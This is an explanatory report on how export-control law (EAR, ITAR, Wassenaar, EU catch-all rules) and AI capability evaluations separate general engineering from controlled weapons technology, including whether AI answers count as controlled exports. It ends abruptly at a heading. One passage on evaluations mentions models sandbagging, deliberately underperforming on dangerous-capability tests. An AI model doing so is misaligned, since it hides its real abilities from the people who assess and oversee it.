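# How General Engineering Competence in AI Models Transfers into Controlled Weapons Technologies

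## Dual-use equipment, control lists and capability tests

Export control is the body of law under which states license foreign sales of weapons and of goods that could help someone make them. Much of what it covers is ordinary industrial equipment and the related software and know-how. AI is now relevant to the subject because AI models do a good deal of ordinary engineering work, and because the developers of the strongest models test them for the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Export officials and model testers both have to draw a domain boundary, a line between a sensitive field and the science and engineering around it, which is difficult because the same skills and often the same machines are used on both sides.

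### What makes an item dual-use

A dual-use item is equipment, software or knowledge with both civilian and weapons-related uses. Official definitions agree on this but differ in emphasis. In a statement explaining its export list, the Australian Government (2024) describes dual-use goods as products that industry developed to meet commercial needs but that may also have a military use. The European Union's dual-use regulation defines them by their possible uses. It covers any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, and expressly includes items that could help in making or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

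Read literally, the European definition of dual-use items covers much of what industry makes, since an army can use a lorry or a laptop. The law stays workable because meeting the definition does not by itself create a licence requirement. Exporters need a licence for dual-use items listed in an annex, known as the control list. They need one for unlisted items only in certain cases, which depend mainly on the expected use or user, under what are known as catch-all clauses. Most items that meet the definition are therefore uncontrolled. Export law similarly restricts technical information, called controlled technology, when someone needs it to develop, produce or use a listed item, but the legal tests leave most engineering knowledge unrestricted.

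### Why ordinary industrial equipment is on the lists

The control lists took much of their present shape after procurement scandals. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces the Australia Group, an arrangement among states that deals with chemical and biological weapons, to a United Nations investigation of chemical weapon use in the Iran–Iraq war. The investigators found that precursor chemicals, equipment and materials had come from several western states. Later in the 1980s, governments tightened their controls again after learning that a network of western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons facility. The group began in 1985 with chemical weapons and their precursors. It added biological weapons in 1991 and later extended its controls to manufacturing facilities and equipment.

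Nuclear controls went through the same change. The guidelines in force until the early 1990s covered goods made specially for nuclear use. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, one party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ran a clandestine weapons programme under those rules, and much of its effort went into buying dual-use items the guidelines left out and using them to build items they covered. In response, the suppliers published a second set of guidelines in 1992 for goods that also have non-nuclear uses. The first heading in the annex to the Group's *Guidelines Part 2* is "industrial equipment".

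The Australia Group has separate common control lists for chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment and for biological equipment, alongside its lists of precursor chemicals, pathogens and toxins. An older version of the European control list, which EU Monitor reproduces, controls some detection and protection equipment even when its users work in civil industries such as mining or food. Control depends on what the equipment can do, so a food company may own a listed item without anyone suspecting it of wrongdoing.

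Control lists reflect practicality as well as danger. The Australia Group says its participants weigh, among other factors, whether anyone has used or sought an item for chemical or biological weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether listing it would hinder proliferation, and whether officials could enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost. An item can therefore stay off the list because it is harmless or because it is too common for a licence requirement to work. Anyone who uses a control list to define a sensitive field for AI testing also adopts its judgements about which controls are practical.

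Listing an item does not ban it. The Australia Group presents licensing as a way to let legitimate trade proceed, and describes the effect of its own measures on total trade as "minimal". But Brockmann records renewed criticism of all such arrangements from developing states, notably in three United Nations General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, which China tabled.

### The four export control regimes

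Four groups of supplier states, known as the multilateral export control regimes, agree on the lists that most national laws follow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, equipment and technology, and also dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear fuel work outside international safeguards. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents, equipment and technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers missiles and other uncrewed aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, plus a wide range of related equipment and materials, most of which it says have other uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its stated aim is to prevent destabilising build-ups without duplicating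 the other three regimes. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1975, while *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives 1992, the year the group's dual-use guidelines came out.

The regimes are informal and work by consensus. The Australia Group's *Introduction* states that participants take on no legally binding obligations, and the group's effect depends on what each state writes into its own law. Consensus also makes the lists slow to change. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, and SIPRI reports that it has been vetoing new entries. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 the European Union and a growing number of states adopted controls on items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had discussed but could not agree to list. The Australia Group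 has the best record of agreeing on changes, but Brockmann sees a problem there that better diplomacy would not solve. A list entry needs a technical description, and the characteristics it would specify are still changing in a young technology.

AI models may themselves count as software or technology under the control lists, and SIPRI finds that how the regimes' standards apply to them is open to interpretation. The lists describe goods and information, but they do not measure how much a capable assistant adds to what a person can already do. Measuring that requires the tests that AI developers run.

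### Capability evaluations, uplift and proxy tasks

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or help a person do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes three common methods that differ in cost and realism. The cheapest compares a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, with those of an older model the developer has already judged acceptable to release. In a more thorough method, experts in the field identify a bottleneck, an ability whose absence keeps most people from causing severe harm, and testers check whether the model supplies it. The most demanding method is a simulation, in which people attempt a long portion of a stand-in task with and without the model.

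Developers connect the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. This kind of threshold describes what people could do with the model's help, so the model's own test scores cannot show whether it has crossed the threshold. Determining that also requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they have.

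A made-up example with bicycles shows how the measurement works. Suppose that researchers recruit 200 adults who have never repaired a bicycle and give each of them two hours to fix a slipping gear. Half of them, chosen at random, have a web browser and a printed manual. The rest have the browser, the manual and an AI model. In the comparison group 45 of 100 people succeed, and in the group with the model 60 of 100 do. Then

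uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it = 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.

The 60% figure would mean little alone, because 45 of the 100 people in the comparison group succeeded without any model. The choice of comparison group matters just as much. If the researchers had denied that group the browser and the manual, fewer of its members would have succeeded, and the uplift would have looked larger even with the same model. Group size also limits what anyone can conclude. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so the model probably helps, but how much is very uncertain. With 20 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −16 to 46 points, and the researchers could not tell whether the model helped.

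Suppose also that the same model, questioned directly, correctly answers 95% of written questions about bicycle gears. The uplift it gives people could still be 15 points, 40 points or zero, because they may describe the fault wrongly, follow the advice clumsily, or find everything they need in the manual.

Testers cannot repeat the bicycle trial with a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that stand in for the one they care about. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results can overstate or understate the danger. A well-organised study gives participants a clear goal, a workplace and materials, which removes obstacles that a malicious person would have to overcome and can make the danger look greater than it is. A study that finds no effect may have missed a real one because it had too few participants or used a scenario slightly different from the one that matters.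 "Proxy" is also used more loosely for a general science or coding benchmark that stands in for ability in a sensitive field. Such a benchmark need not resemble the harmful task, but it is useful only to the extent that the ability it measures rises and falls with ability in the sensitive field.

### Three questions that often run together

People discussing AI and weapons-related engineering tend to conflate three questions: whether general skill transfers, whether anyone can measure the transfer, and whether the result should trigger safeguards or legal controls.

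Strictly, transfer is improvement in one field that comes from learning in another. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models with tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving because, it says, scores on these tests correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. That correlation may be enough for a quick comparison, but it does not establish transfer. A developer who trains a larger model on more text of every kind will probably see its scores in law and metallurgy rise together, even if learning one subject taught the model nothing about the other. Separating the two explanations requires changing what a model learns in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others.

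A test can miss real transfer if the proxy task is badly chosen or the trial is too small. A model may also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to rule out refusal and sandbagging before they interpret a low score as a lack of ability. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against transfer unless the test was good enough to detect it.

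How to respond to a test result is a policy decision. Fifteen points of uplift on a proxy task might be alarming or trivial, depending on how bad the outcome would be, how many people would attempt it, what else stands in their way and how much legitimate work a safeguard would obstruct. A developer can restrict its own model under its own thresholds, while a state can require a licence under laws framed in terms of items, information and end uses. One restriction can apply without the other. A model might cross a developer's threshold because it is good at explaining and troubleshooting, even if its answers contain no controlled technology. A modest program written specially for a listed machine might need an export licence even though it would fail every capability evaluation.

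### Narrow tests and broad tests

A test confined to weapons questions may miss the help that matters if that help is general, such as finding faults, reading data or planning work. Experts choose the questions by guessing which missing abilities hold people back, and they can guess wrong. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model which fails on one named bottleneck may still contribute in ways that nobody evaluated.

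A test of broad competence has the opposite fault: it may flag every good model, because engineering skill is a large part of what customers pay for. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno writes, "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." He argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and that testers should ask what a model adds to the tools a particular actor already has. A general engineering score contains no information about the actor or the constraint. It is also least useful near a threshold, where the decision is hardest. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest benchmark gains unworrying while a model is far from a threshold, but warns that benchmark scores become a less reliable guide to real-world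 ability near one.

One response to false alarms is to accept them. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running another round of tests. This reasoning is sound if a flag leads only to more testing. If a flag instead means that the model stops answering process engineers, or that a company must apply for a licence, false alarms burden people doing legitimate work, and a broad test needs a much stronger justification.

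Export officials had a similar problem in 1991. Their list of specialist nuclear goods did not cover the industrial equipment that one state had used to make such goods, but listing all industrial equipment would have severely restricted trade. They created a second, selective list and kept the goods on it available for peaceful use. This was possible because a machine can be described in a way that distinguishes it from other machines. It is much less clear whether one area of competence in a general-purpose model can be separated from the others in the same way.

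## How export law separates general engineering from controlled technology

Two sets of American rules and one international list show how lawyers have tried to control sensitive knowledge without restricting ordinary engineering. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The international list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In all three, controls on information normally start from a listed item. Lawyers ask what a person must know to make or use that item, not whether a whole subject such as metallurgy is sensitive.

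### "Required" technology

The EAR start with a definition of technology broad enough to cover nearly everything a manufacturing engineer knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information needed to develop, make, use, install, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a spoken explanation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Production alone covers everything from product engineering to quality assurance.

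Most general engineering technology still needs no export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* separates jurisdiction from licence requirements, and labels as "EAR99" the many items that fall under the rules but are not on the control list. The main limit on the controls is a General Technology Note, which restricts them to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The note also appears at the start of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022).

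In the EAR, "required" refers only to the part of the technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an imaginary product X that is controlled only if its performance reaches a certain level. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that performs just below that level. Adding D and E lets the manufacturer reach it. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five technologies.

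So "required" is much narrower than "necessary", and general engineering competence will usually fall among A, B and C. But two features widen the test again. First, D and E stay controlled even when a manufacturer uses them for an uncontrolled product. Second, some list entries set no performance level. Where an entry controls an item because it was designed for military use, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats any technology peculiar to making it as required, "regardless of significance". Whether A, B and C are required then depends on whether they are peculiar to making that item.

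The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to define "peculiarly responsible" in its proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the final rule of the same name left the definition out. The nearest substitute is a remark in the notes on another term, which describes the link as a direct and proximate causal relationship that is "central or special". Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given piece of know-how meets that description.

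The ITAR use a different term, "technical data", and a looser test. According to *§ 120.33 Technical data* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, the term covers information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. The definition does not include the phrase "peculiarly responsible", so on a natural reading it could also cover A, B and C, unless an exclusion applies. The restrictions are also tighter. According to Lawfare, almost any export of technical data to a foreign person needs government authorisation, whereas the EAR offer various licence exceptions.

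European law follows Wassenaar for most goods. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) repeats the General Technology Note, but in the nuclear category it controls technology "directly associated" with the listed goods. This wording seems broader than "required", and nuclear technology is one of the fields that worry AI developers most.

### "Specially designed" items

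Many list entries cover equipment, components or software "specially designed" for some purpose. American law applies this test in two steps, a catch and a release. The catch covers anything that, as a result of its development, has properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item, which by itself would include every screw in a military aircraft.

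The release then excludes most ordinary parts. eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, the ITAR version, releases screws, washers, springs and similar hardware, whatever their shape. It also releases a part whose function, performance, form and fit match those of a part already in production for an item outside the Munitions List. A part can also be released because its developers knew it would serve both listed and unlisted products, or because they made it for general use with no particular product in mind. The EAR contain similar releases.

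To use either of these last two releases, the exporter must have documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts. Two physically identical parts can therefore have a different legal status if only one company kept these documents. Software falls under the same definition, so a program that an AI model writes could be specially designed for a listed item. The closest thing to development records for such a program would be the conversation in which the user asked for it, and neither American definition mentions this situation.

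The Wassenaar list often uses the phrase "specially designed" but does not define it. The list puts its defined terms in quotation marks, and this phrase appears without them. SIPRI reports that some states apply the corresponding software test, "specially designed or modified", more strictly than others.

### Published information, open research and general principles

Even required technology can be exempt from control if it is already public, though the terms vary. Under the EAR, technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. The rule's non-exhaustive examples are open subscriptions, libraries, open conferences, websites that anyone can visit, and manuscripts sent to a journal with the intention of making them public. However, machine-ready files for making firearms and some encryption software stay subject to the EAR even when anyone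 can download them.

The ITAR use the term "public domain", and the channel of release matters more under them than under the EAR. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* compares the two texts. The channels listed in the ITAR include newsstands and bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States. Release in any other form counts only after the responsible government agency approves it. The ITAR text does not mention the internet, and Export Law Blog reports that the State Department once refused to treat online pictures as public domain for that reason. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* now lists open websites in its summary of the rule, but a university's compliance page is not a ruling. Someone who relies on information having been posted online therefore has a stronger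 legal position under the EAR.

Research has its own exclusion, which in the United States comes from a national policy directive, NSDD-189. As Oklahoma State University quotes it, the directive covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast with proprietary research and industrial development. The EAR add that the researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted secrecy restrictions. If a company later decides to keep the results secret, the rules apply to them again. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, not controlled technology given to a laboratory to do the work. The University of Mississippi warns its staff that equipment and training services are also outside the exclusion. Under the ITAR, the work must take place at an accredited American institution of higher learning. Even then, unpublished results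 may need government approval, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*.

Wassenaar and European rules instead exempt "basic scientific research", a narrower concept. The European Commission's text defines it as experimental or theoretical work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily at a practical goal. Because the American exemption depends on whether research is open, an applied engineering project whose members plan to publish everything can qualify in the United States from the first day. In Europe, where the exemption depends on the research's purpose, the same project may remain subject to controls until its results are in the public domain.

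The ITAR expressly exclude "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", but the EAR have no such clause. The EAR do exclude what an academic institution teaches in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory. That exclusion depends on where the material is taught, so it does not cover a private tutor or a chatbot. General principles remain uncontrolled under the EAR mostly because they are already published and are not peculiarly responsible for anything on the control list.

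| | EAR | ITAR | Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a listed item | "Required": the peculiarly responsible part | "Required", without that limit in the definition | "Required" |
| "Specially designed" | Two-step definition | Two-step definition | No definition |
| Public information | Free of limits on passing it on, by any channel | Named channels, or release with approval | "In the public domain" |
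| Research | Open research | Open research at accredited US institutions | Basic research without a primary practical aim |
| General principles | No separate clause; catalogue courses are free | Express exclusion | No separate clause |

### A textbook, a factory and an AI answer

A textbook that explains why metals weaken under repeated stress is on sale and in libraries, so it is published under the EAR and in the public domain under the ITAR. If a teacher rewrites a chapter as private notes, the notes are no longer a publication. They still contain only general engineering principles that universities commonly teach, which the ITAR does not control. Under the EAR, the notes restate published facts and would be very unlikely to meet the "required" test.

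A factory's unpublished, proprietary know-how is harder to classify, because its status depends on the product and on which part of the know-how is shared. Suppose the factory makes product X and its engineers know techniques A to E. If X performs below the controlled level, the know-how is normally free of any list-based licence requirement. If X performs above it, the engineers may generally explain A, B and C to a foreign customer, but need a licence for D and E, the techniques that raise X to the controlled level, where the destination calls for one. This applies to an explanation by telephone as much as to a drawing. If X is a defence article, the distinction between A to C and D to E matters much less, and the company would have to rely on the exclusion for general principles.

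An AI model may combine two published findings into a conclusion that appears in neither. An answer that only restates the findings stays published. If the conclusion is a general principle, the ITAR exclude it and the EAR will hardly ever treat it as required. A specific conclusion that would carry someone from the uncontrolled level of product X to the controlled one is harder to classify, because the conclusion itself was not public and none of the exclusions clearly fits it. A note to the EAR definition of technology supports this reading. Under that note, modifying an existing design creates a new item, and the information behind the modified design is technology for that new item, so the publication of the old design does not cover the change.

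### The argument that AI outputs can be controlled

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* turns this last case into a general claim. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether information is controlled depends on its content, whoever or whatever produced it.
2. Some answers from AI models contain information required for a listed item.
3. Some of those answers fall outside the exclusions.
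4. When such an answer reaches a foreign person, someone has exported it.
5. So that exporter needs a licence wherever the item and the recipient call for one.

The claim about content is the strongest. Neither American definition refers to an author, and a drawing would be as useful to a foreign weapons programme if a machine had made it. Practitioners reason the same way about training data. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* classifies a training set by its informational content, not its file type. A possible objection comes from constitutional law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, accept that the First Amendment may protect model outputs to some degree, and if it does, a regulatory definition cannot remove that protection.

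The Law Reform Institute tested the claim that models already produce such information. The same people ran the test and made the legal argument in Just Security. They worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers questions across several categories of the Munitions List, then assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. They used plain queries and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced likely controlled information in at least one category.

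That result is easy to overread. The Law Reform Institute describes it as a proof of concept, and does not report how often the models succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were six categories and that a model had a 30% chance of producing such information in each, independently of the others. Its chance of doing so at least once would be

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%,

and the chance that all four models would do so is about 0.88⁴, or 60%. "Every model, in at least one category" is thus compatible with models that fail most of the time. Plain queries pull in the other direction, since a determined user would try harder. The tests date from 2025 at the latest, so they also describe weaker models than those on sale now.

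More fundamentally, nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, which matters for the law as well as for the danger. Wrong information cannot be peculiarly responsible for a product's performance, and it is odd to call it "required" for a defence article. An expert can recognise that an answer is the kind of information the rules cover, but whether the rules cover that particular answer depends on whether it works. The test also covered only the ITAR, where "required" has the looser wording, so it does not show how often models produce controlled dual-use technology under the EAR. Nor did it compare the answers with what the same expert could have found in a library, so it does not measure uplift.

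The Law Reform Institute has kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide to getting around the ITAR. This is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or see whether the successful categories were trivial or serious. The finding is good evidence that the legal problem exists, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

### Whether an answer counts as published

Just Security gives three reasons why an AI answer may fall outside the exclusions. Models can combine scattered facts into information that no source contains. Some training data may never have passed through the channels the ITAR recognise. And an answer to one person's question is an individual communication, even if the model is open to everyone.

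The point about synthesis is persuasive when the synthesis is real, for the reason given in the third case, but real synthesis is difficult to prove. A lawyer would have to show that the specific answer appears nowhere in the public record, which is a very large search for a model trained on much of the internet. More often, the answer probably just reorganises published material. The argument is weaker then, because if every element and the connection between them are public, better organisation alone hardly makes the information new.

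A developer could also dispute the point about individual communication. Both American rules treat a subscription open to anyone who wants it as a channel of publication, and many chatbots are open to anyone who signs up. The developer could add that a library also hands its books to one reader at a time. But a library book exists before the reader arrives, and every other reader can get the same one, while a model may generate a reply for a single user and never repeat it. That distinction seems right for a long technical exchange, but less so for a short factual question that gets much the same reply for everyone. The wording of the rules does not settle where one case becomes the other.

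### Who exports an AI answer

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of the item abroad. The ITAR do not expressly define the term but assume something similar. If an engineer emails a drawing to a foreign plant, the exporter is the engineer or the employer. But when an American company's model answers a user abroad with controlled information, nobody at the company has chosen to send that information, and nobody there may know it exists.

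Just Security argues that when a foreign user obtains controlled technology from a model, the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model. The user cannot be the exporter, because the transfer is an export only by virtue of that person's access. The company has imperfect control over the transfer, since it decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil penalties under export law do not depend on fault, so the company would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked its model.

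The argument that the developer is the exporter is weakest where it infers control over the item from control over the service. A developer controls access to the system, but the user's question selects the information, and a company could argue that it does not "determine" the sending of something it could not foresee. However, a rule that left nobody responsible would defeat the purpose of the controls, and the developer is the only American party able to prevent the transfer. On balance, the developer is the most plausible exporter when it also runs the service. Just Security limits its claim to that case and sets aside open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. If one company trains a model and another sells access to it, it is again unclear who the exporter is. A user in the United States who gets an answer and then forwards it abroad resembles an engineer who emails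 technical information abroad.

Releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". An AI company whose foreign employees use its internal models could therefore breach the rules without sending anything abroad. Universities and defence contractors already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine logs, staff screening and access limits.

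No such remedy exists for the public service. Classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. A company that blocked everything that might be controlled would make its model useless for much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, while users could still get answers from foreign models. The Just Security article therefore recommends that the agencies focus on the most sensitive fields and consider what foreign models already provide. When it was published, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. The White House set up a pre-release review in June 2026, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as backed by the threat of export controls, but that review concerns access to whole models.

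### Why a general-purpose model is a poor fit for "required"

Treating the model itself as the controlled item raises a different problem. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI in 2026, notes that controls on technology are tied to specific listed items. He concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not meet the "required" test, even if someone used them to build a model that did. But training data increasingly reflects a particular purpose as people select, label and structure it, and a model trained on it may acquire properties that specifically enable a controlled item. Many arms producers make or commission their own datasets, which makes this link easier to see.

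Brockmann argues that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He does not explicitly say that such models fail the test, but his reasoning about algorithms carries over fairly well. A model that helps with both tax returns and turbine maintenance is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of one listed product, even if it would help an engineer make that product. In the example of product X, the model supplies much of A, B and C, and perhaps occasionally a piece of D.

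This is consistent with the argument about outputs, because a state can leave a general model uncontrolled as an item and still control particular answers from it. Similarly, a reference library is not "required" technology for any machine, though a single confidential report in it may be. A state could also control an unlisted model based on its expected use, as CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* explains. Brockmann would like governments to publish how they apply the "required" and "specially designed" tests to models, since exporters now have to guess.

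### Using the legal tests in an evaluation

An evaluator who needs a domain boundary might want to borrow the one in export law, because it is public, officials have worked on it for decades, and it deliberately excludes general engineering. The "required" test also resembles uplift. Technologies D and E are what a manufacturer must add to the uncontrolled state of the art, much as uplift is what a model adds to a person's other resources.

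The two comparisons can give different results, though, because they have different starting points. The law compares a controlled product with an uncontrolled one and assumes a manufacturer who already has A, B and C. The person whose uplift an evaluator measures may lack exactly those. A model that taught A, B and C well could therefore provide large uplift without disclosing any required technology. The law would treat it as more serious if a model disclosed part of D, even to someone who could not use it.

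The exclusions make the mismatch worse. Published information is excluded because controlling it would be futile and would burden open research. These are good reasons for not requiring a licence, but they have little bearing on whether explaining published material helps someone who could not follow the original. If evaluators counted only outputs that fell outside the exclusions, they would miss most of what a general assistant does. Nationality creates a similar difficulty, because the same answer may need a licence for one recipient and not for another, while a measure of what a model can do should not depend on the user's nationality.

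If each answer also takes an expert hours to classify, a test with thousands of answers is impractical. Models might do some of the classification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* tested language models on assigning items to control categories and called the preliminary results promising, but called for more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. Assigning items to categories is also easier than deciding whether an answer contains the peculiarly responsible part of a technology and whether anyone has already published it.

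The legal tests are better suited to the narrower task the Law Reform Institute used them for, which is checking whether a model discloses controlled information. Experts can grade the model's answers against the legal definitions, provided that they also check accuracy and that the question bank does not itself create an export problem. The "required" test could also help in writing the questions, because the writer must state which listed item is at issue and which piece of knowledge would make the difference. Such an evaluation would measure disclosure, but evaluators would need a separate measure for the help a model gives with the ordinary engineering around the listed item, which the law deliberately leaves uncontrolled.

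## Catch-all clauses: controlling by use instead of by list

A control list covers only what officials have thought to describe. Catch-all clauses cover much of the rest by making the licence depend on who is buying an item and how they will use it. Suppose a manufacturer receives orders for the same unlisted machine from a foreign furniture factory and a foreign purchasing agent. If the sales manager knows that the agent works for a missile programme, only the agent's order needs a licence.

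A catch-all therefore requires a prohibited end use or end user and a link between it and the sale. The link can be the exporter's own knowledge or suspicion, or an official notice, which creates a licence requirement even if the exporter suspected nothing. American and European law use both kinds of link, in different ways.

### Knowledge and notice under the EAR

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security has separate sections there for nuclear uses, missile uses, and chemical and biological weapons uses. Other sections cover military users, military intelligence, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. The section on military users applies to every item under the EAR if the user is Russian, but only to a specific list of items for most Chinese users.

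In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* added the military-intelligence section, the one that later mattered for AI. That section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, prohibits anyone from exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is for a military-intelligence end use in China, Russia or certain other countries, or for one of those countries' military-intelligence organisations. The licence requirement also covers EAR99 items, which are not on any list.

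The rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer knowledge when an exporter consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A bare possibility of misuse does not count as knowledge, since almost any useful product could be misused.

The Bureau may also notify a company that specific exports need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a prohibited use or user. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without public consultation, and the company must stop any of the goods already on their way. The Bureau reviews applications under the military-intelligence section with a presumption of denial, so a letter that relies on that section comes close to a ban.

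According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies that export semiconductors and semiconductor equipment to China. It keeps the letters confidential, and public restrictions often follow. The chip designer Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

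### Knowledge, suspicion and notice under Article 4

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies only to dual-use items that are not on the EU control list. An exporter needs a licence for these items once the national authority has told it that they "are or may be intended" for one of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or parts for illegally exported military goods.

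An American exporter needs a licence as soon as it knows of such a use, even without official notice. A European exporter in the same position must report the use to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

Each member state decides whether suspicion alone is enough to require a licence. Article 4 lets states require one when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists the Czech Republic and Denmark among those that do. Two companies in different member states can therefore have different obligations even if they have the same doubts about the same customer. The American definition of knowledge probably covers some of what Europeans would call suspicion, because a high probability is enough.

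Another clause in the regulation covers technical assistance, which includes instruction and advice. Someone who helps with a listed item and is aware of a prohibited weapons use must notify the authority, unless the help consists of public information or basic scientific research. Member states may extend this requirement to unlisted items. This clause looks like the regulation's closest match to a chatbot answering an engineer's questions, but its drafters had in mind an adviser who knows who the client is.

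Official figures give only a rough idea of how much trade these clauses affect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts "other/non-listed items" at EUR 3.2 billion in 2024, or 9% of individual authorisations by value. That category covers permitted exports, and it is wider than Article 4 because it can include items under purely national controls. Member states refused 487 applications across all dual-use items that year, worth EUR 0.2 billion, but the Commission gives no separate count of refusals under Article 4. These statistics also cannot include sales that companies dropped after a customer gave odd answers.

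The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million for calendar year 2025. That figure measures enforcement as a whole and does not show how often a catch-all was the reason for a licence.

### From model weights to the purpose of training

The United States first tried to control AI models by list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The rule did not cover published weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule controlled weights without addressing whether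 a model as such is technology.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Commentators often describe this announcement as the rescission itself, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found the formal rescission still in the Bureau's plans for the 2026 fiscal year.

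On the same day, the Bureau published guidance on catch-all controls. It warned that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips, for instance to a foreign data centre, if they know the chips will be used to train a model for a party based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who help with such training may also need a licence.

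So within one day the government dropped a control based on a model's characteristics and stressed one based on its use. The guidance applies to a poor model trained for a missile programme but not to an excellent general-purpose model trained by a bank, even if the bank's model would be far more useful to a missile engineer. It restricts the chips and the help rather than the model itself. It also depends on suppliers knowing what their customers are doing, which may be hard to find out because a data centre's customers do not usually disclose weapons work.

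### The letter of 12 June 2026

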